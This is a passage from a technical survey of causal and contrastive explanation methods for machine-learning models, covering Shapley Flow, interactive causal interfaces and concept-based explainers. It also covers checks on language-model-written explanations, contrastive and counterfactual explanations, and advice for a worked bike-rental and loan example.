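| Counterfactual | How much did each fact matter in this particular case? | Structural functions, or a graph and a willingness to report intervals | +40, +10 |

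## Showing the causal links to the reader

A bar chart of causal Shapley values does not show the causal links that produced them. For the bike day, the asymmetric causal scores are +80 for season and −30 for temperature. An explainee who sees only these bars could reasonably conclude that the model reads the season directly and lowers its forecast when the air gets warmer. Both conclusions are wrong for the formula $100\,X_2$. They would be right for the formula $80\,X_1 - 60\,X_2$ in a place where the season had no effect on the temperature, and that model would produce the same forecast of 50 and the same bars. To tell the two cases apart, the explainee has to see whether season acts through temperature.

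### Scores on the arrows

*Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2021) scores the arrows of the causal graph instead of the features. The method measures how the case being explained differs from a comparison case, which for the bikes can be an average day, with season, temperature and forecast all 0. The graph must also include the noise term that affects temperature, here called the day's deviation, which is −0.3 on the day being explained.

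Each arrow works like a channel that carries the value of a cause to its effect. Until the channel opens, the effect still depends on the cause's value in the comparison case. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Set every variable to its value in the comparison case.
2. Choose a variable at the start of the graph, send its actual value along one of its arrows, and recalculate the variable at the other end.
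3. Continue one arrow at a time until the change reaches the prediction. Add the resulting change in the prediction to the score of every arrow on the route.
4. Go back to the nearest unused arrow and repeat until no route is left.
5. Do all of this again with the arrows in other orders, and average the scores.

In the bike example, sending the season first raises the temperature from 0 to 0.8 and the forecast from 0 to 80, so the arrows season → temperature and temperature → forecast each get +80. The day's deviation then lowers the temperature to 0.5 and the forecast to 50, so deviation → temperature gets −30 and temperature → forecast drops by 30 to +50. Starting with the deviation gives the same scores, because the model and the causal links are linear.

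```
season ------------ +80 --+
                          +--> temperature -- +50 --> forecast
day's deviation --- -30 --+
```

The amount entering temperature, 80 − 30, equals the 50 that leaves it. Wang and colleagues call this conservation of flow, and it holds at every variable between the start of the graph and the prediction.

The diagram combines the scores from two of the earlier bar charts. The arrows into temperature show the asymmetric causal scores, +80 and −30. The marginal scores are +50 from temperature to the forecast and 0 directly from season. Each pair adds up to the forecast of 50. Adding all three numbers in the diagram would count the same contribution twice, because the +50 is already the sum of +80 and −30.

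Averaging over orders matters when causes interact. Suppose an alarm sounds if at least one of two sensors detects smoke, and both do. Disconnecting either sensor leaves the alarm sounding, so a test that removed one arrow at a time would give both arrows a score of 0. Shapley Flow assigns the whole change to whichever arrow comes first, so each arrow averages ½.

Wang and colleagues prove that no other way of scoring arrows meets all four of these requirements. The scores of the arrows crossing any cut between the starting variables and the prediction must add up to the total change, and an arrow must have the same score whichever cut it crosses. An arrow that never changes the output must score zero. If two models are added together, each arrow's score in the combined model must be the sum of its scores in the two models.

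They also object that symmetric causal Shapley values make a cause look less important merely because the graph includes its effects. The bike example supports this. If the graph also contained daylight, as the only way the season warms the air, season's symmetric score would fall from 40 to about 27, because season would have to come before two other features, instead of one, to get any credit. In Shapley Flow, season's arrow would still carry +80.

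#### Why age can appear protective

Wang and colleagues applied the method to a US health survey of 9,932 people, with a model that predicted survival from 18 measurements. One of their examples compares a 40-year-old with a 35-year-old. Higher scores mean a greater predicted risk of early death.

| Feature | Marginal | Conditional | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | +0.10 | −0.26 | +0.16 |
| Serum magnesium | +0.02 | +0.20 | +0.02 |

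Going by the conditional score, being five years older seems to protect this person, although older people in the data die earlier. This happens because the person's magnesium level is typical of someone older than 40. If the explainee learns the magnesium level first, the expected age rises above 40, and so does the expected risk. Learning the actual age then lowers both, so age gets a negative contribution.

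Wang and colleagues describe this as age stealing credit from other variables. For magnesium, credit appears to move the other way, since its score rises from 0.02 to 0.20 because of what it indicates about age. Shapley Flow avoids the problem by letting influence run only from causes to effects. Its diagram shows that age raises the predicted risk both directly and through blood pressure, which explains why the asymmetric score is higher than the marginal one.

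The example illustrates the method but is not evidence about health, since Wang and colleagues drew the graph themselves and call it an oversimplification. In a separate check on linear models, Shapley Flow made no errors for direct or indirect effects, while marginal, conditional and asymmetric scores each got at least one kind wrong. The check used a given graph, so it tested the algorithm and not whether the graph's causal links were correct. Shapley Flow also needs a complete graph. Causal Shapley values can use a partial one, and Wang and colleagues leave open whether Shapley Flow could too.

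### Letting the explainee change a variable

A static diagram shows one comparison, but *Outcome-Explorer* (Hoque and Mueller, 2021) lets the user change a variable and watch the effects pass through the graph. Each variable has a circular knob, and a bar shows the predicted outcome. The thickness of an arrow shows the size of the effect, and its colour shows the effect's direction.

In the main example, a model predicts house prices. Highway access and distance from the city affect how industrialised an area is, industrialisation and highway access affect property tax, and property tax affects the price. If the user sets the property tax to 300, the arrows into it blur, because its usual causes no longer determine it. Changing the highway access then leaves the tax at 300. Clicking a cross beside the variable makes the interface calculate its value from its causes again.

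Each variable has a second knob, in another colour, so the user can keep one house fixed and change a copy of it. Other panels show similar houses in the data and let the user return to earlier settings. A "realism meter" shows how common the chosen combination of values is, which helps the user spot the impossible cases described in the second section.

Outcome-Explorer explains a model built on the causal graph, not an arbitrary black box. An expert runs a causal discovery algorithm, corrects the arrows and estimates their strengths, and the resulting graph makes the predictions itself. The explainee therefore sees the actual model rather than an approximation of it. A bank that already uses a different model would have to replace it or connect it to the graph to explain its decisions this way, and Hoque and Mueller did not test such a connection. They acknowledge that causal models may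 be less accurate than more complex ones.

The knobs also have a narrower use than they may seem to. In a bike version of the interface, the explainee could enter the actual day, release the temperature and set the season to 0. The forecast would then go to 0, which is the answer for an average day, rather than −30, the answer for this particular day, because releasing the temperature discards the day's deviation. To answer questions about a particular day, the interface would have to store the deviation as a separate variable, as Shapley Flow does.

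Hoque and Mueller limited the graph to about five to nine variables, and note that real applications can have hundreds. Three machine-learning researchers who tried the interface asked for disclaimers because lay users might assume that a causal link found in one setting holds everywhere. In a small study, lay users made fewer changes to variables that could not affect the outcome when they used a simplified version of the interface than when they used SHAP charts.

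### Explaining a black box through named concepts

*DiConStruct* (Moreira, Bono and colleagues, 2024) draws the graph over concepts that people can name, such as the colour of a bird's wing or a suspicious delivery address. Sani and colleagues do this too, but *DiConStruct* also explains single predictions. Its explainer is a surrogate, a separate model trained to imitate the black box's score. The black box does not change, so adding the explanation does not reduce its accuracy.

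The analyst supplies the concepts, examples labelled with them, and a causal graph. The graph can come from experts or from causal discovery, which Moreira and colleagues used in their tests. The explainer then learns the strength of each arrow. One part turns the raw input into a separate noise term for each concept, and a training penalty keeps these terms independent. Another part works through the graph from causes to effects, calculating a probability for each concept and an estimate of the black box's score. Training adjusts the explainer to match both the concept labels and the black box's score.

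For each case, the reader sees the graph with coloured arrows and a bar chart of concept attributions. To compute an attribution, the explainer sets a concept to "present" and then to "absent", and adds up the absolute changes in the estimated score. The bars therefore show the size of an effect but not its direction, and they do not add up to the prediction. Moreira and colleagues call the changes total effects, but the procedure they describe keeps the other concepts fixed, which would leave out any effect that passes through another concept.

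The explainer was tested on 11,788 photographs of birds, in which the black box had to recognise warblers, and on transactions from an online retailer, in which it had to detect fraud. The comparison method, a concept bottleneck, predicts the concepts and then uses them to predict the score. It has no arrows between concepts. Fidelity is 100% minus the average gap between the explainer's score and the black box's.

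| Data | Explainer | Concept accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | DiConStruct, same arrow strengths for every case | 75.4% | 94.3% |
| Birds | DiConStruct, arrow strengths vary by case | 75.1% | 98.8% |
| Birds | Concept bottleneck | 75.5% | 93.9% |
| Fraud | DiConStruct, same arrow strengths for every case | 82.6% | 96.6% |
| Fraud | DiConStruct, arrow strengths vary by case | 82.5% | 99.3% |
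| Fraud | Concept bottleneck | 82.6% | 96.2% |

The highest fidelity figures are less impressive than they look. When arrow strengths vary by case, the explainer receives the black box's score as an input, so it can match the score even if the concepts miss something the black box relies on. With fixed strengths, it doesn't receive the score, and its fidelity is close to that of the bottleneck. High fidelity is also easy to reach because only about 13% of the photographs show warblers. If the black box gave scores near 1 for that share of the photographs and near 0 for the rest, an explainer that always answered 0 would reach about 87%.

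High fidelity would not show that the arrows between concepts are correct either, because a graph can help reproduce a score without describing how the concepts cause one another. Moreira and colleagues tried graphs from three discovery algorithms and one graph with no arrows between concepts, and the table gives the best-performing graph for each version. In their fraud example, a poor customer history makes other warning signs more likely, but a reader would need separate evidence to accept that as a fact about customers.

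### Turning scores into sentences

Many readers prefer sentences to graphs, and developers increasingly use language models to turn attributions into written explanations. According to *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), a study by Martens and colleagues found that general users considered such explanations more convincing than SHAP output alone in 93% of cases. However, the text may present an attribution as a causal finding, a danger that *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) also points out.

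People also make this mistake when no language model is involved. Sarpong and Commey found published papers that claimed a feature "caused" a prediction, or that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by its score. The second claim is false in the bike model, where temperature has a marginal score of +50 but raising it by one unit would increase the forecast by 100.

A language model can also misreport the attributions themselves. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, combined SHAP and LIME scores for a loan applicant and gave the four largest to a small, 2.7-billion-parameter language model. The applicant earned $92,000 and wanted to borrow the same amount, and the credit model predicted a 94% risk of default. The language model's text gave age, income, home ownership and the plan to use the loan for a venture as reasons for the high risk.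 According to the attributions, age, income and the venture had lowered the risk. The text also omitted the size of the loan, which had by far the largest score.

The language model had the direction of each supplied score in its prompt. Pratama and Tseng think its general expectations about credit overrode the scores. The prompt also called for a comparison with typical cases and a recommendation, both of which encourage claims that go beyond an attribution. This was one case with one small model, so it does not show how often such errors occur.

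They recommend three automatic checks on the finished text:

- Every feature it names was among those supplied.
- Every stated direction matches the sign of the score.
- It mentions the feature with the largest score.

Other researchers use similar checks. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) compares the values, signs and ranks of features in the text with the SHAP table. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) sends errors back to the language model for correction. *NEURON* (2026) measures coverage, and the features mentioned in its clinical texts accounted for about 94% of the total SHAP scores.

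None of these checks would catch an invented cause. For example, "the temperature raised the forecast because people enjoy cycling in mild weather" names the right feature, gives the right direction and mentions the largest marginal score, but neither the scores nor the causal graph contains anything about what people enjoy. *How good is my story?* (2024) treats such additions separately, as assumptions that cannot be checked against the SHAP table. It explores ways to measure their plausibility, but a plausible reason may still be false.

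It is unclear how often language models add causes when they write up attributions. The nearest measurement is from a related task. In *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to explain unusual days in students' phone and activity data, and collected 14,922 explanations. The models often blamed stress, fatigue or social withdrawal without enough evidence. Another language model judged each text against a list of possible overstatements. With an open prompt, it marked an average of 30% to 39% of the items about unsupported causes per text, depending on the dataset. This is not the share of texts that contained an invented cause.

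Telling the models to stay within the evidence reduced the overall overstatement score by about 40%, but the effect varied widely. GPT-5-nano's score fell by about 60%, while Qwen-2.5-7B's fell by 6% to 18%. Giving the models more data did not reliably help, because they sometimes used the extra details to build another story. All three models are small, and sensor records differ from attributions, so the percentages may not apply to attribution explanations. Still, the results are a good reason not to rely on the prompt alone.

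### Choosing and labelling the links

A full causal graph may have too many arrows to show. Wang and colleagues display the ten with the largest scores, but choosing arrows one at a time can disconnect causes from the prediction. Suppose the day in the bike example had been exactly as warm as the yearly average. The arrow from season to temperature would carry +80, the arrow from the day's deviation to temperature would carry −80, and the arrow from temperature to the forecast would carry 0. A rule that kept only large scores would remove the last arrow and leave both causes with no path to the forecast. It is safer to select whole routes from a cause to the prediction and combine the rest into one arrow marked "other" so that the numbers still balance.

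The explanation should include the largest links and any smaller link that accounts for a surprising result. In this example, it should mention the cool weather behind the day's modest forecast, even though season has the larger score.

Each link should carry a label that distinguishes claims about the model from claims about the world, because the two need different evidence.

| Link | Claim about | Suitable wording | How to check it |
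|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature → forecast | The model | "The model forecasts more rentals when the temperature is higher" | Change the input and run the model |
| Season → temperature | The world | "Days at this time of year are usually warmer than average" | Weather records |
| Day's deviation → temperature | The world | "This day was cool for the season" | Compare it with the seasonal average |
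| Mild weather → wish to cycle | The world | Leave it out | Evidence about riders |

The number on an arrow may depend on both the model and the world it describes. Season's +80 comes from multiplying 0.8, a fact about the weather, by 100, the weight the model gives to temperature. If the analyst retrains the model, the +80 may change even though the weather has not.

The explanation should show uncertainty on the causal link it concerns. A solid arrow can stand for a well-established cause, a dashed arrow for an assumed one, and a line without an arrowhead for an association whose direction is unknown. If the size of an effect is uncertain, the explanation can give a range. For example, if the effect of season on temperature might be from 0.7 to 0.9, season contributes between 70 and 90, and the day's deviation between −20 and −40. The explainee should see these ranges together because the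 two contributions must add up to 50. The +50 from temperature to the forecast does not change, because it depends only on the model.

General warnings are a weaker solution. In *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody can list everything an explanation leaves out, and that a long list would overwhelm people. They propose adding a second explanation that fills the gap most likely to mislead. The two should overlap enough for people to connect them, but not so much that the second is redundant. A bar chart and a small causal graph of the same case would fit this description. Xuan and colleagues had not yet tested the idea on users.

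If a language model writes the text, the analyst can check that every causal claim matches an arrow in the graph, in addition to Pratama and Tseng's three checks. The program that extracts the claims may make mistakes, so high-stakes uses still need a person to review the text. When a text fails a check, the system can instead use fixed sentences with the numbers filled in, as Pratama and Tseng suggest.

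Under these rules, an explanation of the bike forecast could read:

> The model forecasts 50 more rentals than on an average day of the year. Days in this season are usually warm, which adds 80, but this day is cool for the season, which takes away 30. The model uses only the temperature; we added the effect of the season on the temperature from what we know about the weather.

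## Explaining why this outcome occurred and not another

Suppose a bike-rental manager expected a forecast of 80 and wants to know why the model predicted 50 instead. The prediction of 50 is called the fact, and the expected 80 is the foil. A contrastive explanation includes only the factors that led the model to predict 50 rather than 80.

Naming a foil, the outcome that did not occur, can make an explanation much shorter. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, imagines a program that labels a photograph "crow". A full answer to "why crow?" would list the beak, feathers, wings, feet and colour. Someone who asks "why crow and not magpie?" has already recognised a bird, and magpies have beaks and feathers too, so the useful answer is that a magpie would have white colouring and a larger wingspan. Miller takes this rule from the philosopher Peter Lipton, whose Difference Condition says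 that an explanation should cite a cause of the actual outcome that has no counterpart in the foil's case.

The same fact needs a different explanation when the foil changes. The bank robber Willie Sutton reportedly told a journalist that he robbed banks because that was where the money was. This explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but not why he was a robber.

The philosopher Dennis Temple objected that "why P rather than Q?" only means "why P and not-Q?", so contrast adds nothing. Lipton replied that answering the second question takes far more knowledge, because the answer must include all the causes of P and all the reasons Q did not occur. People can often answer the first while knowing very little. For example, someone who knows only that an insect has four wings can explain why a program called it a bee rather than a fly, which has two.

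### Contrast in a causal model

Miller formalizes the Difference Condition for structural causal models, building on Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's notion of an actual cause. Roughly, a set of variable values is an actual cause of an event if (1) the values and the event both occurred, (2) some other values of those variables would have prevented the event, perhaps with further variables held at their actual values, and (3) no smaller subset of the values meets the first two conditions.

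A contrastive cause is a pair, $\langle X = x,\ X = y \rangle$, in which $X$ is one or more variables, $x$ their actual values and $y$ the values that go with the foil. It has to meet five conditions:

1. $X = x$ is at least part of an actual cause of the fact.
2. The foil did not occur.
3. In some hypothetical situation that the model allows, $X = y$ would be at least part of a cause of the foil.
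4. The two halves of the pair have no value in common.
5. No larger set of variables meets the first four conditions.

In Miller's example, a program classifies insects and spiders by their features. Bees and flies both have six legs, five eyes and compound eyes, so condition 4 excludes these features. The two remaining pairs are a stinger instead of none and four wings instead of two. Changing only one would produce a creature that fits neither description, which the program would label "unknown". Miller proves that making all the changes together brings about the foil.

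Whether a contrastive cause counts as an explanation depends on what the person receiving it already knows. It must tell her something she was unsure of and include nothing unnecessary. If she has already counted the insect's wings, the explanation should mention only the stinger. A loan applicant usually knows her own income but not the bank's rule. Miller's general version covers this case by letting an explanation include part of the model.

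The definition also separates two kinds of question. "Why did the bank refuse me rather than approve me?" has a hypothetical foil. "Why did the bank refuse me but approve my colleague?" compares two events that happened, so the explainer can look up the colleague's data and needs no hypothetical situation. The "but" form also suits asking why a system's answer changed after an update. Miller points out that few researchers in explainable AI have considered this kind of question.

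Miller acknowledges that nobody can prove such a definition correct, and he supports it with small worked examples and proofs that it has properties philosophers expect. The definition can be used only if the explainer already knows the causal model. It also provides no way to choose between foil values. For example, if any income above a threshold would have secured a loan, every such income satisfies the conditions.

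### Rules that separate two outcomes

Suppose a bank scores applicants by doubling their monthly income in thousands and adding their years in their current job. It approves a loan if the score is at least 12. An applicant who earns 3,000 a month and has been in her job for four years scores 10, so the bank refuses her.

Van der Waa and colleagues developed a method that finds the contrast without looking inside the model. *Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees* (2018) uses a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no conditions until each reaches an end point, or leaf, with an answer. The method works as follows:

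1. Collect cases similar to the one being explained and record the model's output for each.
2. Train a decision tree on them to tell the foil from every other outcome.
3. Find the leaf that contains the case being explained.
4. Find the closest leaf that predicts the foil.
5. List the conditions on the path to the foil's leaf that are not on the path to the case's own leaf, merge any that overlap, and put the result into a sentence.

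For the loan, the tree might first test whether income is at least 4. If it is lower, the tree might then check whether the applicant has been in her job for at least six years. Her leaf and the nearest "approved" leaf then differ only in this last condition, so the explanation is that she has been in her job for less than six years.

In *Contrastive Explanation for Machine Learning*, Robeer (2018) reports that foil trees agreed with the models they explained in 94% of cases. The explanations were 78% shorter than non-contrastive ones and took 60 milliseconds each to produce.

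Foil trees are causal only in a weak sense. Their conditions show which input values change the output of an imitation of the model, but not how one feature affects another, such as pay rising with years in the job. The tree also learns from associations among the sampled cases, so if two features rise and fall together, it may split on one that the model does not use. Agreement of 94% between the tree and the model would not rule this out.

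### The expected consequences of two plans

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, to make a series of decisions, as in playing a game or steering a robot, by rewarding it for good results. The agent's learned rule for choosing actions is its policy. The foil in this setting is another course of action the agent could have taken. *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) presents a second method, which compares the expected consequences of the agent's course of action with those of the foil.

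Their example is an agent that crosses a grid while avoiding traps, a forest and a monster. A user asks why it moves up and then right, instead of right until it reaches a wall and then up. The method answers in five steps:

1. Train a transition model, which predicts the next state of the world from the current state and an action, unless one already exists.
2. Train classifiers that translate states and actions into terms the user understands, such as "next to the monster" or "in a trap".
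3. Turn the user's question into a foil policy.
4. Simulate the agent's own policy and the foil policy for a number of steps.
5. Translate both simulated paths and report the differences.

The third step uses the values that the agent has learned. $Q_t(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent expects after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The method adds a bonus, $Q_I$, for the actions the user asked about:

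$$Q_f(s,a) = Q_t(s,a) + Q_I(s,a)$$

The bonus shrinks with distance $d$ from the current state, in proportion to $e^{-(d/\sigma)^2}$, so the simulated agent gradually returns to its usual behaviour. It may also depart from the user's plan if other actions bring more reward in the long run. Van der Waa and colleagues count this as an advantage because it shows how the agent would behave. But the simulated foil can then differ from the one in the question, and the explanation should make this clear.

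The fifth step treats each path as a set of situations and outcomes. The basic version lists only what occurs on the agent's path but not on the user's. In the grid, this could leave out the main reason for the agent's choice, since a monster that threatens only the user's route would not appear. A fuller version also lists what occurs only on the user's path. Neither version counts repetitions, so if one route spends one step in a forest and the other spends ten, neither version lists the difference.

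The method is causal in that it sets the actions and predicts what follows, which is Pearl's level of intervention. It has no causal graph, so it doesn't show how an action leads to its consequences. Its predictions are only as good as the transition model. Showing only the most probable path also leaves out unlikely disasters, although van der Waa and colleagues mention that the analyst could model the full range of paths instead.

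In a pilot study, 82 people saw pairs of example explanations for the grid, chose the one that helped them more to understand the agent, and said which properties had guided their choices. They preferred explanations that addressed the agent's whole strategy and gave ample information. Van der Waa and colleagues caution that the best single move was usually obvious in such a simple grid, so explaining it may have seemed trivial. The study measured preference, not understanding, and contrast was not among the properties that participants could name. The preference for ample information also seems to conflict with the idea that a foil helps by leaving things out.

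### From action to goal

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal et al., 2019) supplies the missing chain between an action and its consequences with an action influence model, a structural causal model with the agent's actions attached to the arrows. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that each variable has a separate equation for every action that affects it. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) describes the model as a collection of causal models, one per action. A developer draws the graph, and the equations are learned by regression while the agent trains.

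To answer "why this action?", the method follows the arrows from the action to the variables it changes and on to the agent's goal. In a strategy game, building a barracks might lead to more soldiers, and more soldiers to more destroyed enemy buildings. To answer "why not build a depot?", the method computes the values these variables would have had under the other action and reports the differences. For example, a depot might have left the agent with only 5 soldiers instead of 12, and 5 would be too few to attack. Simple sentence templates turn the differences into text.

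This explains more than a list of consequences does, because the user can see why the soldiers matter. The explanation also depends on a causal graph that someone must supply beforehand, as Madumal and colleagues acknowledge. As with other causal graphs, it can fit the data well even if an arrow is wrong.

A fixed causal graph is especially hard to supply when several agents react to one another. Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that a graph for a setting such as traffic would grow too large and need constant revision. Their method goes back to a moment before the decision, simulates many ways events could have continued, and looks for features that correlate with the decision across the simulations. It can explain that an autonomous car changed lanes because the vehicle ahead was slower and braking.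 It also compares the rewards with and without the decision, which can show that the car changed lanes to reach its destination sooner. The method still ranks causes by correlation within the simulations, so two features that vary together there may be hard to separate.

### Necessity and sufficiency

A contrast can also be a matter of degree. Let $X$ be a feature and $Y$ an outcome, each either 1 or 0, and let $Y_{do(X=0)}$ be the outcome that would have occurred if someone had set $X$ to 0. The probability of necessity applies to cases where both were 1, and the probability of sufficiency to cases where both were 0:

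$$PN = P(Y_{do(X=0)} = 0 \mid X = 1, Y = 1)$$

$$PS = P(Y_{do(X=1)} = 1 \mid X = 0, Y = 0)$$

In the earlier drug study, the chance that the drug would have saved an untreated patient who died was a probability of sufficiency. The probability of necessity is the chance that a treated survivor would have died without the drug. Based on the same data, this probability is between about 21% and 68%.

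The loan rule shows how the two can differ. Suppose that refused applicants with an income of 3 are spread evenly over zero to five years in their jobs. If their income rose to 4, only those with four or five years would get a loan, so the higher income's probability of sufficiency is one in three. Suppose also that approved applicants with an income of 4 are spread evenly over four to thirteen years. If their income fell to 3, only those with four or five years would lose the loan, so the higher income was necessary for one in five.

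*Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals* (Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi, 2021) presents LEWIS, a method that uses such probabilities as feature scores. The necessity score is the probability that a favourable decision would have been lost if the feature's value had been lower, and the sufficiency score is the probability that an unfavourable decision would have been reversed if the value had been higher. A third score combines the two. *Counterfactual Explanations of Black-box Machine Learning Models using Causal Discovery* (2024), which applies LEWIS to credit ratings, notes that this combined score can serve as a general measure of feature importance. If a feature's values have no natural order, LEWIS infers one from the model's outputs.

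Unlike Shapley values, these scores do not add up to the prediction, but each one answers a question that a person might actually ask. Computing the scores requires a causal model, because raising one feature may change others. Galhotra and colleagues give conditions under which historical data are enough to estimate the scores or at least bound them. They confirmed that the estimates were accurate on synthetic data, where the true scores are known.

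#### Scores for face classifiers

The 2025 framework of Bjøru and colleagues, which explains classifiers through named concepts, also uses the probability of sufficiency as its main score. They tried it on a classifier that labels celebrities in photographs as young or old. A generative network altered the photographs, and the score was the probability that the classifier's answer would change from "young" to "old".

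| Change to the photograph | Probability of changing to "old" |
|---|---|
| Grey hair | 31.8% |
| Glasses | 0.2% |
| No makeup | 0% |
| Old age, with hair and glasses following from it | 97.2% |

Grey hair was sufficient for 58% of the men but only 18% of the women. The difference could come from a bias in the classifier or from the generator, which produced poorer images of grey hair.

Including the causal links noticeably changed the results in some cases. A second classifier judged whether faces were attractive. Among young women without makeup whom it had judged unattractive, adding makeup changed its judgment with a probability of 41% when the calculation included makeup's effect on the apparent shape of the nose and eyebrows. Treating the concepts as independent reduced this to 35.3%. Allowing for unknown structural functions gave an interval of 40.1% to 44.2%, so in this case ignoring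 the links changed the estimate more than not knowing the functions did.

Bjøru and colleagues compared these scores with results from TCAV, a non-causal method that tests whether moving towards a concept inside the network raises the output. TCAV ranked arched eyebrows as the most helpful change for both sexes, but their probability of sufficiency was only 3.4% for women and 0.3% for men. TCAV may attribute to eyebrows the effects of concepts that accompany them. But the methods also measure different things, since a change can raise the output without taking it past the threshold.

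The graph's arrows came partly from a language model, and Bjøru and colleagues checked the generator by looking at samples. They call the work a proof of concept.

### What an explanation must say to be safe to act on

Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, sets probabilities aside and assumes a fully known, deterministic causal model. He distinguishes three kinds of explanation, which the loan rule can illustrate:

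| Kind | What it tells the explainee | Loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient explanation | What guarantees the outcome | An income of 6 guarantees approval, however short the time in the job |
| Counterfactual explanation | What would have changed the outcome | With an income of 4 and the same four years, the bank would have approved |
| Actual cause | Which fact helped to secure the outcome, compared with a named alternative | For an applicant with an income of 7 and 13 years, an income of 7 rather than 5 |

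In the last row, the applicant's income of 7 guarantees approval by itself, since twice 7 is 14, and so do her 13 years. Lowering her income would not have changed the decision, so there is no counterfactual explanation in terms of income alone. But an income of 5 would not have guaranteed approval by itself, which makes 7 rather than 5 an actual cause. This is useful to know if she is considering a job that pays less, because her approval would then depend on her years.

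Requiring explanations to be actual causes also rules out some factors that guarantee an outcome but are misleading as explanations. In another of Beckers's examples, a fire sets off the sprinklers, which put it out and save the building. If the sprinklers work, the fire is sufficient for the building to survive. But it is not an actual cause of the survival, because without a fire the building would have been certain to survive whether or not the sprinklers worked.

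Beckers mainly adds that an explanation must specify which variables people should leave alone. In his loan example, the rule adds income to five times savings, and savings grow with income. An applicant with an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000 needs an income of just over 100,000 to get the loan if her savings stay fixed, but just over 85,000 if they grow with her income as usual. If she hears only the lower figure, she may think that savings no longer matter, spend some and lose the loan. The explanation must therefore include the assumption that her savings will keep growing with her income.

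He proves that the differences between these notions largely disappear if no feature affects another. Many tools that advice-givers could use make this assumption, which rarely holds.

### What the loan applicant should change

The applicant with an income of 3 and four years in her job could hear several pieces of advice:

| Change | Income | Years in job | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
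| None | 3 | 4 | 10 | Refuse |
| Raise the income input alone | 4 | 4 | 12 | Approve |
| Raise the years input alone | 3 | 6 | 12 | Approve |
| Move to a job that pays 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 | Refuse |
| Stay one more year, with a pay rise of 0.5 | 3.5 | 5 | 12 | Approve |

The second and third rows are what researchers in explainable AI usually call counterfactual explanations, which are similar cases that get a different prediction. They describe the model correctly, but "raise your income to 4" could be harmful advice. The obvious way to follow it is to change jobs, which resets the years to zero and lowers the score to 8. A new job would have to pay 6 for the applicant to be approved immediately.

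"Stay two more years" errs in the other direction. If pay grows by 0.5 with each year in the job, $t$ more years give a score of

$$2(3 + 0.5t) + (4 + t) = 10 + 2t$$

so one year is enough. The calculation depends on the causal link from years to income. With a rise of only 0.25, the score after one year would be 11.5 and the bank would still refuse. Two years would suffice even without any rise, as long as her pay did not fall. Good advice would tell her that one year is enough if she gets the usual rise and that two are enough in any case.

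The mistake about the new job comes from modelling the wrong intervention, not from a wrong formula. Setting income to 4 by intervention leaves the years unchanged, as a pay rise from her present employer would. Changing jobs intervenes on a common cause of both features. An explanation meant as advice should therefore name the action and account for all its effects, not just the feature to change.

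The reason for a refusal may be something the applicant cannot act on. *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems* (2024) distinguishes contrastive explanations, which give the reason the foil did not occur, from counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have brought it about. An applicant may use a contrastive explanation to judge whether the bank treated her fairly and a counterfactual one to plan her next application.

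### Attributions against a foil

An ordinary feature attribution can answer a contrastive question if the analyst replaces the average baseline with a case in which the foil occurred. Let $x'$ be that case. The value function takes the known features from the case being explained and the rest from the foil case:

$$v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})$$

The Shapley values then add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, the difference the explainee asked about. A feature with the same value in both cases gets an attribution of zero, whatever its weight in the model, which is the Difference Condition in numerical form.

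For the bike manager, the foil case is an ordinary day of the same season, with a temperature of 0.8 and a forecast of 80. Season scores 0 because both days share it, and temperature scores 100 × (0.5 − 0.8) = −30. The chart now has a single bar, which answers the manager's question by showing that the lower temperature accounts for the whole difference between the two forecasts.

The loan example shows how much the choice of case matters. Suppose the average applicant has an income of 2.5 and has held their job for three years.

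| Baseline | Baseline's score | Income | Years in job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant (2.5 and 3 years) | 8 | +1 | +1 |
| Approved applicant (5 and 3 years) | 13 | −4 | +1 |
| Approved applicant (4 and 4 years) | 12 | −2 | 0 |
| Approved applicant (3 and 6 years) | 12 | 0 | −2 |

Both features count in the applicant's favour when she is compared with the average, which doesn't explain why the bank refused her. When she is compared with approved applicants, the refusal is explained by her income or her years, depending on the comparison. All four rows are correct, so anyone free to choose the baseline could also choose which reason to give. The explanation must therefore state which comparison it uses.

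These scores again describe only the inputs. To include the causal link, the analyst can split income into starting pay and the part that comes from years in the job. The applicant's starting pay is 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1, and the starting pay of the approved applicant in the second row is 5 − 0.5 × 3 = 3.5. Starting pay then scores −5 and years +2, of which 1 is direct and 1 comes through income. The total is still −3, but the score for years now includes the effect of her extra year on her income.

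If the model chooses among several classes, the foil can be another class for the same case. The analyst then attributes the difference between the two class scores to the features. Suppose a beak adds 2 to both "crow" and "magpie", while black wings add 1.5 to "crow" and subtract 1 from "magpie". The beak then contributes 0 to the difference, and the wings contribute 2.5.

### When the explainee does not name a foil

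People often ask only "why?" and expect the listener to know which alternative outcome, or foil, they have in mind. Miller reports that people are good at inferring the foil from context, but a program has much less context. A wrong guess can produce an explanation that is true but doesn't answer the question. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) gives the example of someone who drank water because he was thirsty. His thirst explains why he drank, but not why he chose water over tea.

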